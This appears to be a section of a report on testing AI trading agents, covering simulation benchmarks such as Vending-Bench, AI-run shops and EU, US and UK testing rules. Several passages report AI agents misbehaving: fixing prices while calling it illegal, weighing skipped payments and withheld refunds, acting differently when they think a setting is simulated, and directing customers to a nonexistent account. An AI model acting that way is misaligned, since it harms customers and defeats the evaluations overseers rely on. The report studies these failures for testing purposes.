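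All 3,505 accounts on DX Terminal Pro, the same company's earlier platform, held real money, and users had the same five sliders as on DXAP. When a user's written strategy conflicted with a slider, agents on DX Terminal Pro generally followed the slider. On DXAP, where most money was pretend, agents often followed the text instead and traded far more frequently than the slider setting called for. Barton and colleagues attribute this contrast to the platforms' different software. The models and markets also differed, so the contrast doesn't show that real money makes agents more obedient.

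#### Models that notice the simulation

Vending-Bench provides more direct evidence that models recognize a simulation and reason about it. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built the benchmark, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the company's post on Claude Fable 5, reports that the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway. The model also considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated.

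An evaluator who sees such behavior can't tell whether the agent would treat a real customer the same way or acts like this only when it believes nobody can be hurt. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, discussed this problem in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026). Some misconduct has a simpler explanation. In an example from the talk's slides, also published by AI Engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund of 3.50 dollars and then weighed keeping the money because "every dollar counts", a reason that would apply equally in a real shop.

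A trading agent that thinks the money is pretend might take larger positions because nobody can lose anything, or smaller ones because it suspects that someone is grading it. The tester can measure part of this effect in the sandbox by telling the agent in half the runs that it is trading a paper account, and leaving that out of the rest. If median leverage differs between the two groups by more than it does between identical runs, the agent is responding to the description.

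A proper comparison needs real accounts. The tester could set up ten pairs of small accounts, choose by coin toss which one in each pair holds real money, and show the agents in both the same fields. If the agents can't tell the accounts apart, a consistent difference in results must come from fills, fees or the exchange's rules. Repeating the experiment with the accounts labeled would show the effect of knowing which accounts hold real money. This would cost little next to a full deployment, but surprisingly, no trading platform seems to have published such a test.

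### From a simulated shop to real ones

The best-documented move from simulation to real money involves AI agents running shops. The shops don't trade on margin, so we can't determine from them how a leveraged agent would behave, but they show how a simulation can miss the main cause of failure.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a follow-up to Vending-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts and free items. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up a customer's offer of 100 dollars for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost 15 dollars online, saying it would keep the request in mind.

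In Vending-Bench, other AI programs played the customers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson thought contact with human customers was the biggest reason the agent did worse in the real shop. The agent might have done better in an ordinary office, though, because the shop's customers worked at an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

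The Decoder reports that the business became profitable in its second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and more elaborate supporting software. Anthropic had also added shops in New York and London. Because these changes overlapped, the profit can't be credited to the newer models alone.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that one agent received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and soon placed large unnecessary orders. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) reports that another agent ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café with no stove. A high balance in the simulation doesn't rule out mistakes like these, because a simulator that doesn't model the kitchen's equipment wouldn't count the egg order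 as a mistake.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that Andon Labs used lessons from its real shops in the newer version of the simulation, which includes dishonest suppliers and delays. After every surprise in the pilot, a trading tester should likewise add the event to the sandbox and check that the sandbox now reproduces the loss.

The shops' main problem, agents being talked into discounts, also matters for trading agents that read messages from strangers, as Lobstar Wilde's transfer showed. A sandbox for such an agent needs people, or at least realistic imitations of them, who ask for money and argue. An agent that sees only prices and its own account doesn't face this problem.

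### Changes that void the verdict

The pilot and the sandbox test one configuration, and someone will eventually change it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls a change material if it may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance, and expects firms to retest after one. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, different risk controls, a replaced data supplier and a retrained model. Applied to a financial agent, the principle gives roughly the following:

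| Change | What happens to the verdict | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin, short selling or options enabled after a cash-only test | Void | Everything, with a margin engine |
| New model version | Void for anything the agent decides | All agent runs; the tests of the margin engine still stand |
| New prompt or strategy text | Void if it could affect a trade | Recorded situations first, then the full test if choices shift |
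| Higher risk or frequency setting | Void unless the test included that setting | All agent runs at the new setting |
| New asset | Void for liquidations and drawdowns | Runs with that asset's prices, depth and maintenance margin |
| New venue or margin rules | Void for liquidations and debt | The old orders under the new rules, then new runs |
| Lower leverage cap, enforced by the broker | Usually stands | A check that the broker rejects larger orders |

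Testing a few settings and assuming the rest are safe is risky. DXAP's liquidations clustered at the maximum frequency setting, which was five, so a tester who tried a momentum agent at settings one, three and four would probably have approved it at five.

A new model needs new runs. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, which could mean that replacing the model matters less than the table suggests. But they compared the trades the models chose, which doesn't show that the models would use the same leverage or react the same way to a margin call.

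Changes that the tester doesn't notice are more dangerous. Ren and colleagues point out that companies that host models can update them, so the model now trading may not be the one that passed the test. What the agents see can change too. DXAP shows its agents the three assets that have risen most. Agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just off the list, although the two were in much the same market state. If the platform lengthened the list to five, the agents would probably trade different assets without any change to the model or prompt.

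ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Such changes also make a track record harder to interpret, as with the paper account run by Jia and colleagues. Early versions of the software could use margin, later ones sold positions differently, and the last added a guard that kept spending within the available cash. The account's 34.5 percent return therefore doesn't describe the performance of any one version.

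A tester can catch many unannounced changes by recording the model version, prompt and settings with every order, and by giving the agent the same set of recorded situations each week. If the agent's leverage or choice of assets changes from one week to the next by more than it varies between repeats of the same situation, the tester should treat the agent as new. This testing is affordable, since Barton and colleagues spent 8.25 dollars running the 416 situations with Qwen3.7-Plus and 203.61 dollars with Claude Fable 5.

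### What regulators require

The main EU, US and UK texts and programs on testing trading systems do not explicitly require simulating leverage, liquidation or venue default, though some require limits on these risks in live trading.

#### European Union

The most detailed testing duties are in RTS 6, the EU's standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm, which the European Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 19.7.2016* (2016). Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The firm must make sure the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. Before deployment, it must also set limits on the number of assets and venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on positions, much like those in the pilot above.

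RTS 6 also requires a yearly stress test that includes twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This only shows whether the firm's computers can handle the load, so an agent with leverage of 20 could pass and still be liquidated the next day.

Other articles require firms to set limits on market and credit risk, monitor their exposure continuously, and plan for suppliers becoming unavailable. A supervisor could reasonably expect a firm that trades on margin to include margin calls in its "stressed market conditions", but the text doesn't say so. ESMA's briefing doesn't add such a test either. ESMA describes the briefing as nonbinding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Under the briefing, a firm remains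 fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others. These duties apply to firms, not to a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account.

#### United States

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade securities on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also recommends testing the controls regularly.

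The rule's financial controls are meant to limit the broker's exposure. The broker may have complied fully even if an agent loses a customer's entire $10,000 through orders within the thresholds. The rule doesn't require the broker to simulate what the customer's agent would do in a crash.

US banks have separate guidance on the models they use, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced most of the previous guidance in April 2026. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real results and restricting a model's use if the bank needs it before validation is complete. Both ideas suit a staged pilot. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should decide for themselves what controls such systems need. CRA's *Model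 Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that in July the agencies were still planning to ask the public for information about generative and agentic AI.

#### United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, offers a voluntary program that comes closer to a staged pilot. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), the program is for firms that want to test nearly market-ready AI systems in controlled real-world conditions. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, support the firms.

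The second group of eight firms includes Barclays and UBS. *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (Jones, 2026) lists investment support, credit score insights, money-laundering detection and identity checks among the uses being tested, but not leveraged trading. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to *FS25/5* (2025).
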